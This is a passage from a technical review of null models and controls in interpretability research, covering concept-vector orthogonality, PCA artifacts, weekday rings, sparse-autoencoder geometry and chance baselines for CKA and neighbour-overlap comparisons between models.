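Park and colleagues took the random-parent result as evidence that high dimensions alone do not explain the orthogonality. But for a concept u and an unrelated concept r, u · r is close to zero, so (u − r) · r is close to −‖r‖². The cosine is then about −‖r‖/√(‖u‖² + ‖r‖²), which is −0.71 if the two vectors have equal length. Random vectors would produce the same contrast, a criticism Lee and colleagues also make. The comparison does rule out the explanation that the difference vector is orthogonal to whichever concept is subtracted, but the critics' nested nonsense categories do not depend on that explanation.

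Shuffling is the better control, and on the full word lists it supported the critics, because the cosines stayed near zero after shuffling. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix, using essentially the calculation for nested lists given above. When all the words are used, the child's list lies inside the parent's, which is enough to produce near-zero cosines.

To break the nesting, they estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words. The shuffled cosines then dropped to about −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero. The drop follows from the same calculation. If each concept uses a share f of its words, the expected inner product of child and parent is still L²/N, but the parent's squared length rises to L²/(fN) because it averages fewer words. The expected inner product of the parent with the difference between child and parent is therefore −(L²/N)(1/f −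 1). For f = 0.7 and a child with 40% of its parent's words, the cosine is about −0.21.

Real vectors avoid this drop because the words for a concept share a component. That component accounts for most of the length of the *animal* vector, and any large sample of animal words recovers it. Shuffled data has no such component, so the vector's length comes only from the particular words in the sample. The 70% test is therefore good evidence that concepts have stable vectors.

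It is weaker evidence for orthogonality in particular. If the children divide up a parent's words, the parent's average is the weighted average of the children's. For any vectors, then, the steps from parent to child, weighted by the number of words, sum to zero, and so do their inner products with the parent. The data could only have shown that some children lie further along the parent's direction than others, for example if mammals were more "animal" than birds. Near-zero cosines mean that the children are about equally far along it. A random half of the animal words would pass too, so the test does not distinguish real subcategories from arbitrary ones.

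### Siblings, unseen words and interventions

The last row of the table is evidence that the vectors reflect meaning. *Mammal* and *bird* have no words in common, so nesting cannot make their vectors similar. Their cosine is positive in the real data, as expected if both vectors contain an *animal* component, and near zero after shuffling.

Park and colleagues also fitted each concept vector to 70% of its words and measured how far the other 30% project along it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for words in the concept and 0 for other words, the held-out words projected close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words fell to about 0. This answers the objection about nonsense categories, since a vector fitted to words with nothing in common cannot predict where a new member projects. The result supports the existence of concept vectors, which both theorems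 depend on, but not the theorems' conclusions.

The intervention test has weaker controls. Park and colleagues took the direction from *plant* to *animal*, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the model's final activation. On average, the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.1, while the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Whitened vectors have variance 1 along every direction, so a random direction would shift the log-odds of two random words by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Almost any direction would therefore have about as little effect on the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word.

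The rise of 5.1 was measured on the same words used to find the direction, so it is less impressive than it would be on unseen words. The direction between the averages of two random groups of 100 whitened vectors raises the log-odds by √(2 × 2,048/100), or 6.4, on those same words. Park and colleagues report two other rises, 9.8 and 14.4. Whether these exceed chance depends on the number of words in each group, because smaller groups give larger chance effects.

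The revision did not add a baseline for the polytope plots. Park replied that the paper's contribution was to give concept vectors a length as well as a direction, from which polytopes follow. He acknowledged that the words spread out somewhat around the corners, whereas the theory says they should be concentrated there. The critics' objection to the simplices therefore stands. Under the paper's own definition, a set of unrelated words like {dog, sandwich, running} has a polytope too. The extra condition for a "natural" category, that the model can produce any mixture of the options, implies only that the corners are in general position, as random points already are.

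### Replications and later use

When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's word vectors without whitening them, the parent–child cosines were no longer near zero, which they attribute to the ordinary inner product being the wrong one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on the unwhitened matrix found no meaningful features, though its only evidence is example words. Neither comparison shows that Gemma's particular covariance matters. Acharya and colleagues' fake whitening, which uses random eigenvectors, would be a suitable control.

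In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) reproduced the near-zero cosines in Gemma 2B and looked for a possible cause. They found that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other in text more often, and that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They then built artificial word vectors using only the fitted curve and no language model, and ran the same test. The steps from parent to child were again nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to the parent, even without noise.

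The artificial vectors contain the hierarchy by construction, so this null preserves the structure. It tests Park and colleagues' explanation that orthogonality arises because a model needs to change which animal it is talking about without changing whether it is talking about an animal. If word-pair statistics are enough to produce the orthogonality, then the orthogonality is not evidence for that explanation.

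Nava and Wyart's prediction is easier to test. In their theory, the largest principal components of the word vectors separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate finer branches. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the leading components of Gemma's vectors with the predicted ones. One of their controls shuffles the vectors among the positions of a single tree, which keeps the same vectors and the angles between them. The real vectors matched the prediction better than this control did, and better than vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama than in the unembedding matrix, and Park and colleagues' theory is also limited to that matrix.

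Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, report the pattern at every layer in their analysis of vision and language models. They represent each concept by the average activation of its examples. Parent and child have an average cosine of 0.72, the step between them is nearly orthogonal to the parent, and the steps to two siblings have a cosine of about −0.30. If a parent's average is close to the average of its children's, the last two results follow from arithmetic. The steps to k children then sum to about zero, and if they have similar lengths, their average cosine is about −1/(k − 1), or −0.33 for four children. Shuffling examples among the children of each parent would give similar values for both results, so it would be a demanding control for any claim that the model arranges siblings in a special way.

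Later papers have built on this geometry. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) assumes that the levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal and tests whether sparse autoencoders can recover such concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) imposes orthogonal steps and regular simplices on its concept vectors by design, which can be useful whether or not language models arrange their concepts that way. The dispute over the geometry matters more for the autoencoder test, because its relevance to real models depends on how closely their concepts follow the assumed geometry.

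## Circles, clusters and other shapes seen in projections

Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a plot has two or three, so every picture of a shape depends on a projection. Researchers usually project onto the leading principal components, but principal component analysis (PCA) can turn pure noise into smooth curves. A researcher who fits the projection to a few points can produce almost any shape.

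### Smooth curves from random walks

Suppose a path starts at the origin of a d-dimensional space and takes T independent random steps of length 1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved in 2018 that when d and T are large, the path's projections onto its principal components trace smooth curves.

The reason is that random steps in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The positions after s and t steps share their first min(s, t) steps, so their inner product is about min(s, t). PCA depends only on these inner products, because the scores on each component form an eigenvector of the centred T × T table of them. As a function of s, min(s, t) is straight except for a kink at s = t, so its second derivative is zero everywhere else. An eigenvector f(t) with eigenvalue λ therefore satisfies λf″ = −f, which has sines and cosines as solutions. Centring forces the slope to be zero at both ends, which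 leaves only cosines:

score on component k after t steps ∝ (1/k) cos(πkt/T)

share of variance on component k = 6/(π²k²)

For a long random walk in many dimensions, the first three principal components hold 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and the projection onto the kth component approximately follows cos kθ. A plot of the second component against the first is a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. A plot of the third against the second crosses itself and forms a loop with two tails, which could be mistaken for a cycle. A smooth curve or a high share of variance in a few components is therefore not evidence that a path has structure.

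Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied this to the path of a network's weights during training and found that the variance shares resembled those of a random walk with drift. The same caution applies to plots of an activation's path through the layers, since the residual stream is a running sum of updates. A simple null can be built by randomly flipping the sign of each step and summing the steps again. This keeps each step's length and the line it lies on, but removes any consistent drift.

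### How a line becomes a horseshoe

A similar curve appears when items have a natural order and their similarity falls smoothly with the gap between them. For example, a model's activations for 1950 and 1951 may be very similar, while 1900 is about as different from 1950 as it is from 1990. Points with these distances cannot lie on a straight line, because on a line the distance between the ends equals the sum of the steps. In the random walk, the distance between two positions is the square root of the number of steps between them. The ends of seven consecutive positions are therefore √6, or about 2.4, step lengths apart instead of 6, so the path has to bend.

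When items are ordered by similarity, the leading eigenvectors of their similarity table are approximately a half wave and a full wave. Plotting one against the other gives an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes analysed this effect in 2008, using votes in the US House of Representatives as an example. An arch is good evidence that the items are ordered by similarity, but its curvature is not a further finding about the model. If the ends of the arch come close together, it can look like a circle.

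### Finding a ring in any seven points

In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in language models' activations. They found the circles by searching through clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions. They also showed that editing activations along such circles changed the models' answers to questions like "Which day comes two days after Monday?"

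A circle found by fitting a projection is weak evidence unless the fit has a control. Suppose the average activations for the seven days, c₁ to c₇, are unrelated vectors of length L at right angles to one another. Project them onto the two directions

p = Σ cos(2πi/7) cᵢ and q = Σ sin(2πi/7) cᵢ

The inner product of cⱼ with p is L² cos(2πj/7), and with q it is L² sin(2πj/7). In these coordinates, the days form a regular heptagon in calendar order, and renumbering them gives a regular heptagon in any other order. The same holds for any seven linearly independent vectors under a suitable linear map.

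A linear probe trained to place each day on a circle can succeed on noise. Testing it on new prompts about the same seven days does not rule this out, because each day's average activation stays in roughly the same place. A better test is to fit the probe on six days and check where it places the seventh.

PCA is less flexible because it ignores the labels, but researchers can still choose which components to plot. Seven centred points span at most six dimensions, so there are up to 15 pairs of components to choose from in each layer.

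### The null for a ring of seven

Shuffling which day goes with which average activation tests whether the order of the days matters. Each ring corresponds to 14 of the 5,040 orderings, so there are only 360 different rings, and the p-value cannot be lower than 1/360. N items can form (N − 1)!/2 different rings, so the lowest possible p-value for a cycle of length N is 2/(N − 1)!.

| Items in the cycle | Different rings | Smallest possible p-value |
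|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 360 | 0.0028 |
| 12 | 19,958,400 | 0.00000005 |

If rotations and reflections count as the same ring, the four seasons can be arranged in only three distinct rings. A test that shuffles the labels therefore can't give a p-value below 1/3, however perfect the ring looks. The seven weekdays have 360 distinct rings, few enough that a researcher can score them all instead of sampling shuffles.

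The test must also include the search for the best view. If the day names are unrelated to the positions, each plot has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the days in calendar order around its centre. A researcher who inspects all 15 pairs of components in each of 20 layers sees 300 plots, and should expect about 0.8 of them to show this order by chance. A maximum-statistic null corrects for this search.

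### Relabelling the days

Besides shuffling labels, David and Fomin ran a relabelling test on the scrambled weekdays. It addresses the possibility that the model keeps one fixed arrangement and that the score reflects only which names the researchers attach to the points. They recorded activations for the same seven words under the normal order and under a scrambled one, and then scored both sets against both orders. These are the rank correlations for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model:

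| Order stated in the prompt | Fit to calendar order | Fit to scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.87 | −0.10 |
| Scrambled | −0.04 | +0.84 |

A fixed arrangement would give the same scores in both rows, but the scores differ, so the test rules it out. David and Fomin also compared the activations from the scrambled prompt with all 5,040 orderings, and the stated order tied for the best fit. They report that 15 orderings shared the top score, but the number must be a multiple of 14, because each ring appears 14 times among the orderings.

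The test does not establish that the days form a ring. If the days lay along an open curve, with the distance between two days growing with their gap in the sequence, their distances would still have a rank correlation of 0.62 with those of a ring. In Qwen, prompts that stated an open line gave a correlation of +0.65 with the ring, almost as high as the +0.71 from prompts that stated a cycle. The difference was larger in Gemma, at +0.39 for the open line and +0.72 for the cycle.

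David and Fomin therefore use two further measures. The closure ratio divides the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours, so a closed ring scores about 1. The other measure is the correlation with a ring minus the correlation with a line. For seven items, it is +0.38 for a perfect ring and −0.38 for a perfect line.

| Prompt | Gemma: closure ratio | Gemma: ring minus line | Qwen: closure ratio | Qwen: ring minus line |
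|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list only | 2.09 | −0.06 | 1.96 | −0.29 |
| List that also names the last and first days together | 2.19 | −0.10 | 1.84 | −0.25 |
| List that states the last day leads to the first | 1.09 | +0.16 | 1.36 | −0.08 |

Mentioning the two end days together is not enough to close the ring (middle row). Stating that the order wraps around closes it in Gemma, but Qwen's arrangement remains slightly closer to a line.

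They also looked for loops with persistent homology, a method that connects points at increasing distances and records how long each hole survives. In two Gemma models, the main loop for a stated cycle lasted 8 and 11 times as long as in random points of the same number and dimension. But when the prompt stated a tree, which contains no loop, the main loop in Qwen still lasted 4.7 times as long as in random points. Random points are therefore too easy a baseline, and a prompt that states a tree is a better one.

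A real ring may account for only part of the arrangement. The effective dimension is 2 for seven points on a flat circle and 6 for seven unrelated points of equal length. For weekdays with no stated order, it was 4.8 in Gemma and 5.0 in Qwen. Seven random draws from a distribution with an effective dimension of 40 would average about 5.1. The evidence for a ring is therefore the order of the weekdays, since unrelated activations could produce about the same overall shape.

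### Crystals and lobes among sparse-autoencoder directions

In 2024, Li and colleagues reported structure at several scales in the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. The smallest structures were "crystals", such as a parallelogram in which the step from *man* to *woman* is parallel to the step from *king* to *queen*. The parallelograms became much clearer after the team used linear discriminant analysis to remove distracting directions, such as one for word length.

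Discriminant analysis can create this pattern for the same reason that a fitted probe can create a heptagon. If there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, some projection will separate the pairs into tight clusters for any grouping, even a random one. To test whether the crystals are an artifact, a researcher can assign the pairs to relations at random and refit the projection, or check whether new pairs fall into the right clusters.

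At a larger scale, Li and colleagues grouped latents that tend to be active on the same text. These groups also occupied different regions of the space, which the paper calls lobes, and one lobe held latents for mathematics and code. The groups matched the lobes far more closely than expected if the directions were random. A latent's position is therefore related to its use, but the autoencoder's training objective could produce some of the match.

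Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give an argument that bears on this. A sparse autoencoder approximates the table of activations A by ZD, where Z records how strongly each latent is active and the rows of D are the directions. Multiply the co-activation of each pair of latents by the inner product of their directions, and add up all the pairs:

tr(ZᵀZDDᵀ) = tr(DᵀZᵀZD) ≈ tr(AᵀA)

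The result is the total squared length of the activations, which is always positive. Fel and colleagues suggest that a positive correlation between geometry and use may therefore be built into any method that reconstructs activations linearly. But the sum includes each latent paired with itself, and those terms are positive anyway, so the identity does not guarantee that different latents used together will align. A stricter control for lobes would be to train an autoencoder on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations and measure the agreement there.

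### Coherence in a dictionary of visual concepts

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, a vision model with 768-dimensional activations. They tested whether the autoencoder's directions are as close to orthogonal as the superposition hypothesis suggests. They compared the cosines between these directions with those from random directions and from an approximate Grassmannian frame, a set of directions arranged to make the largest cosine as small as possible.

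No set of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions can have a root-mean-square cosine below about 0.036, and random directions already reach that value, so it is more useful to compare the extreme cosines. Among half a billion pairs of random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.21. The learned dictionary had far more extreme cosines than either baseline, and some of its pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, though most were still almost orthogonal.

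This rules out a dictionary whose directions are spread as widely as possible, but the excess coherence could come from the training method rather than from how the model organises concepts. The method required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Such averages inherit the activations' shared mean and dominant directions, so even arbitrary averages would tend to be more coherent than isotropic directions. Random averages of the same activations would be a fairer baseline.

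Fel and colleagues also found that the 100 concepts most relevant to each visual task were more similar to one another than concepts chosen at random from the same dictionary, a control that keeps the dictionary's anisotropy. Choosing directions that align with a common target makes them similar to each other, but only slightly. The 100 of 32,000 random directions that align best with a single target would have an average pairwise cosine of about 0.012.

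### Shuffling coordinates to test parallel directions

Zeng and Wang used eight task conditions, which combine two hidden rules, two responses and two outcomes. They scored all 35 ways of splitting the conditions into two groups of four.

The parallelism score pairs each of the four conditions in one group with one in the other, subtracts their average activations, and averages the cosines between the four differences. It keeps the best of the 24 possible pairings. A second score measures generalisation by training a classifier on three conditions from each group and testing it on the remaining two. The null shuffles the coordinates separately in each condition and also keeps the best pairing, so it accounts for that choice and for the number of dimensions.

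This null scrambles the conditions' shared uneven spread, which can make meaningless splits look significant. In the extreme case where all eight averages lie on one line, every difference between them points one way or the other along it. A split then has a perfect parallelism score if some pairing makes all four differences point the same way. By a standard counting argument, exactly 14 of the 35 splits have such a pairing, wherever the points lie on the line. Permuting coordinates separately destroys the common axis, so these meaningless splits would easily score above the null. Ranking the rule's score among all 35 splits of the same activations would keep the axis, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/35, or 0.029.

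Zeng and Wang's main finding is that in sessions where a model inferred the hidden rule, the rule's parallelism score was 0.08 higher and its generalisation score 0.09 higher than in other sessions. They tested these differences by shuffling session labels across all 11 models. However, larger models inferred the rule more often and also tended to have stronger rule geometry, so the test mixes the effect of inference with the effect of size. Shuffling labels within each model would avoid this problem.

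### Random local bases

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) tests whether one dictionary of features can describe a whole layer. Javidnia sorted 200,000 activations from Llama 3.2 3B into 128 clusters and gave each cluster its own coordinate system, made from its 32 leading principal components. Javidnia then estimated the rotation between neighbouring clusters' coordinate systems in two ways, from activations near the border and from the overlap of the axes. The disagreement between the two estimates is called shearing. Combining the disagreements around a closed loop of clusters gives the holonomy, which is zero if the loop returns every vector to its starting position.

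The null replaces each cluster's principal components with 32 random orthogonal directions and keeps the clusters and their neighbours.

| Measure | Principal components | Random local bases |
|---|---|---|
| Average holonomy | 0.554 | 1.002 |
| Median shearing | 0.206 | 0.644 |

Under the null, the holonomy is what complete scrambling would give. For a random k × k rotation h, the squared distance from the identity is 2k − 2 tr(h), and the trace averages zero. Javidnia divides the distance by √(2k), so the normalized distance is about 1.

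The control shows that the coordinate systems of neighbouring clusters fit together much better than arbitrary ones. Javidnia's central claim, however, is that they do not fit together perfectly, and the random bases do not test this. To support the claim, the measured holonomy must exceed what the method would produce if a single coordinate system fit the whole layer. That value need not be zero, because the rotations are estimated from limited data and each coordinate system leaves out most of the 3,072 dimensions. Running the method on covariance-matched random vectors would give a more relevant baseline.

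Some of the measured mismatch appears to be estimation error. When Javidnia removed the least reliable links between clusters, the average holonomy fell from 0.554 to 0.456, though only 17 of the 84 loops remained. At one border, the shearing estimate fell from 0.074 with 256 activations to 0.040 with 2,736.

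## Comparing the representations of two models

Two models have separate coordinate systems and often different dimensions, so cosine similarity can't meaningfully compare a direction in one with a direction in the other. Researchers instead run the same n inputs through both models and check whether the inputs relate to one another in the same way in each. The similarity scores they use can be high even for models that have nothing in common, and this inflation increases with the models' width and depth.

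### Three similarity scores

Let X and Y be the tables of activations from the two models, with one row per input and d₁ and d₂ columns respectively. Each column has its mean subtracted. For any table A, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

CKA starts from XᵀY, which records how each coordinate of one model varies with each coordinate of the other, and divides its squared size by the sizes of the same products within each model:

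CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA can also be computed from two n × n tables, one per model, each containing the inner products between that model's representations of every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or rescaling either space leaves it unchanged.

Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating (and, if it helps, reflecting) one set of points onto the other as closely as possible:

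distance = minimum over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖

The orthogonal Procrustes distance requires two tables, X and Y, with the same number of columns. The squared distance equals ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Gröger and colleagues convert the distance to a similarity, 1 − distance/‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k inputs closest to input i in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and averages the share they have in common:

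overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

CKA and Procrustes distance depend on the distances between all pairs of inputs, so researchers call them global. Neighbour overlap is local because it depends only on which inputs are nearest to each input.

### What unrelated data score

Suppose the rows of X and Y are independent of each other, and each model's coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1. Every entry of the cross-covariance XᵀY/(n − 1) then averages zero, but its expected square is 1/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ entries, so

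expected ‖XᵀY/(n − 1)‖² = d₁d₂/(n − 1)

When there are far more inputs than dimensions, the two terms in CKA's denominator are about √d₁ and √d₂, so CKA is about √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), which is of order d/n.

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues give an exact version for any data, a known result in classical statistics. If one shuffles the rows of Y, the average CKA over all shuffles is

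√(d_eff(X) · d_eff(Y)) / (n − 1)

where d_eff is the effective dimension defined earlier, computed from the sample's own spectrum. Shuffling scrambles the inner products between different inputs, but each input's inner product with itself stays on the diagonal of the table. The diagonal entries are positive in both models, so they agree even when nothing else does.

For isotropic data with d dimensions in both models, the formula gives about d/(n + d). These are the values for 1,024 inputs:

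| Width of both models | CKA of unrelated isotropic data | Neighbour overlap of unrelated data, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.0098 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.0098 |

Real activations have lower baselines because they are anisotropic. Two layers, each with an effective dimension of 40, would have a chance CKA of about 0.04 regardless of the models' width. The baseline therefore differs from layer to layer.

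Neighbour overlap has the same baseline at every width. If the models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01.

Procrustes similarity has the same problem as CKA. For unrelated isotropic data of equal total variance, it is close to −0.41 when inputs far outnumber dimensions, 0.29 when their numbers are equal, and close to 1 when dimensions far outnumber inputs. In the last case, each model's points form a nearly regular simplex, like the random words in the dispute over polytopes, and one simplex can be rotated almost exactly onto the other.

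Width also inflates CKA between related models. Gröger and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA of two partly related isotropic representations approaches 1 as they get wider. For example, with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as about 0.85, while unrelated representations would score 0.80. Subtracting this baseline and rescaling recovers the true value, since (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

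Depth is a second source of inflation. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that is the best of 768 scores. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers were all independent noise, and the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two layers.

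### Debiased CKA

One way to correct the width problem is to remove the diagonal that causes it. Let K and L be the two tables of inner products with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The debiased estimate of how strongly the tables agree is

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term of H(K, L) sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the centring. Debiased CKA is H(K, L)/√(H(K, K) H(L, L)). Its average over shuffles is exactly zero, and its typical magnitude under shuffling is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

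Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, showed why this matters for comparisons with the brain, where recordings often have more columns than rows. They compared two image networks with fMRI and MEG recordings for the same images. Ordinary CKA gave similar scores across many network layers, and the scores barely changed when they shuffled the data. Debiased CKA was sensitive to the true pairing, and they used it to show that the apparent agreement was an error.

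*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar failure. Adding isotropic noise to one of two sets of activations raised ordinary CKA, although noise can only obscure what the sets share. Debiased CKA did not rise. The shuffle formula explains the rise in ordinary CKA, because noise spreads variance over more directions and so increases the effective dimension.

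Brain recordings capture only a sample of neurons, which causes a further bias. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) introduces an estimator that corrects for the sampling of both inputs and neurons.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as shadows of the world that produces them. One of several reasons they give to expect convergence is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should leave models with fewer options.

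Huh and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from neighbour overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more similar to one another than those that did poorly were. To compare vision with language, the researchers gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that aligned more closely with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

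The absolute agreement is modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA 3B, using 1,024 image–caption pairs and k = 10. So the two models share on average 1.35 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

### The re-test with shuffled pairings

Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so a similarity score could rise with capability even if the models were not converging. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 12 language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and 17 vision models from five, giving 204 model pairs. They used 1,024 image–caption pairs, as Huh and colleagues had, and reported the best score over all layer pairs.

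Their null repeats the layer search, as a maximum-statistic null does. They shuffled which caption went with which image, applied that one shuffle to every layer of the model, recomputed the scores for all layer pairs, and kept the highest. As in a search over neurons, sharing one shuffle preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. After a few hundred shuffles, they set the threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the real and shuffled maxima together. For a real maximum s, the calibrated score is

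s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

| Similarity score | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs, DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

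After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models were still significantly similar by both global and local scores, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. Calibration weakened the evidence that the two kinds of model become more similar in overall geometry as language models improve, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. Comparing language models with video models gave the same pattern, though neighbour overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

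Gröger and colleagues say the global trend largely disappeared, but a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. It is also uncertain, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.45 has a p-value of about 0.14, so it is compatible with either no trend or a fairly strong one.

They present their conclusion as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours, but models can share neighbours without sharing distances. Their "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods, is therefore weaker than the Platonic one.

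They also argue that models agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. They tested this with a version of CKA that replaces the inner product of two inputs with exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance between them. With σ = 0.1, most model pairs scored no higher than chance. But if typical distances are around 1, any two different inputs then have a similarity of about e⁻⁵⁰. Each model's table of similarities is almost exactly the identity matrix, which shuffling the inputs leaves unchanged, and the raw scores were close to 1. The test could hardly have detected agreement at that setting, so it is weak evidence that distances differ.

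Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffles assume the image–caption pairs are exchangeable. If several pairs came from the same Wikipedia article, for example, the shuffles would have to keep them together. Gröger and colleagues also say that they report calibrated evidence for convergence, not proof that it is present or absent, so a flat calibrated trend does not rule out global convergence. A shuffle also cannot show that training produced the agreement, because untrained networks can resemble trained ones.

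### Calibrating the best layer

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove the CKA trend. Each layer pair has its own chance level, which grows with the layers' effective dimensions. The maximum over shuffled scores therefore tends to come from the pair with the highest chance level. If a different pair produced the best real score, the threshold reflects layers that did not produce that score. The same problem arises in a search over neurons if their scores are on different scales.

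Suppose the best real CKA is 0.50 for a small language model and 0.55 for a large one. If the highest chance level is 0.20 in the small model and 0.40 in the large one, the calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.25. Calibration reverses the trend, even though the layers with the best real scores might have the same low chance level in both models.

Shi and colleagues predicted the thresholds from the effective dimensions of each model's layers, and the measured thresholds followed the predictions. They then calculated the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size within four families, averaged over the vision models:

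| Language-model family | Sizes (parameters) | Best-layer CKA, raw | Best-layer CKA, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the trend survived because the raw score grew by 0.024 each time model size doubled, while the threshold grew by only 0.006. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance to either the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

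This is a good reason not to treat the re-test as evidence against global convergence, but it is not strong evidence for convergence either. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, which can be ordered in six ways, so no trend in those families can have a p-value below 1/6. Choosing a layer in advance avoids the search but may miss the layers that correspond. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum does not fully solve the problem. On LLaMA-1 it also reversed the trend, to −0.88, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted, and in the simulations by Gröger and colleagues it left some of the inflation from depth in place.

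Debiased CKA should avoid the problem, since its chance level is zero at every layer. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06 in any family, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues report. Gröger's group correlated the scores with capability across families rather than with size within a family, but this difference alone does not explain why calibration would matter so much for a score whose baseline is zero.

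How researchers prepare the activations can matter even more than calibration. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1. With clipping, Shi and colleagues found that CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size in the middle layer of BLOOMZ models, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 after subtracting the chance level. Without it, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. The result covers one model family at one depth, but it shows that the trend in neighbour overlap, which persisted after calibration with shuffles, can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values.

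### How local the shared neighbourhoods are

With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the data, and some may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 and added more image–caption pairs to the pool of possible neighbours. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA shared 13.5% of their nearest neighbours with 1,024 pairs but only 0.8% with 15 million, which is still about 12,000 times the chance level. When k was always 1% of the pool, the overlap stayed stable.

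Comparing models of the same kind controls for pool size. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools, so a larger pool alone does not make the overlap collapse.

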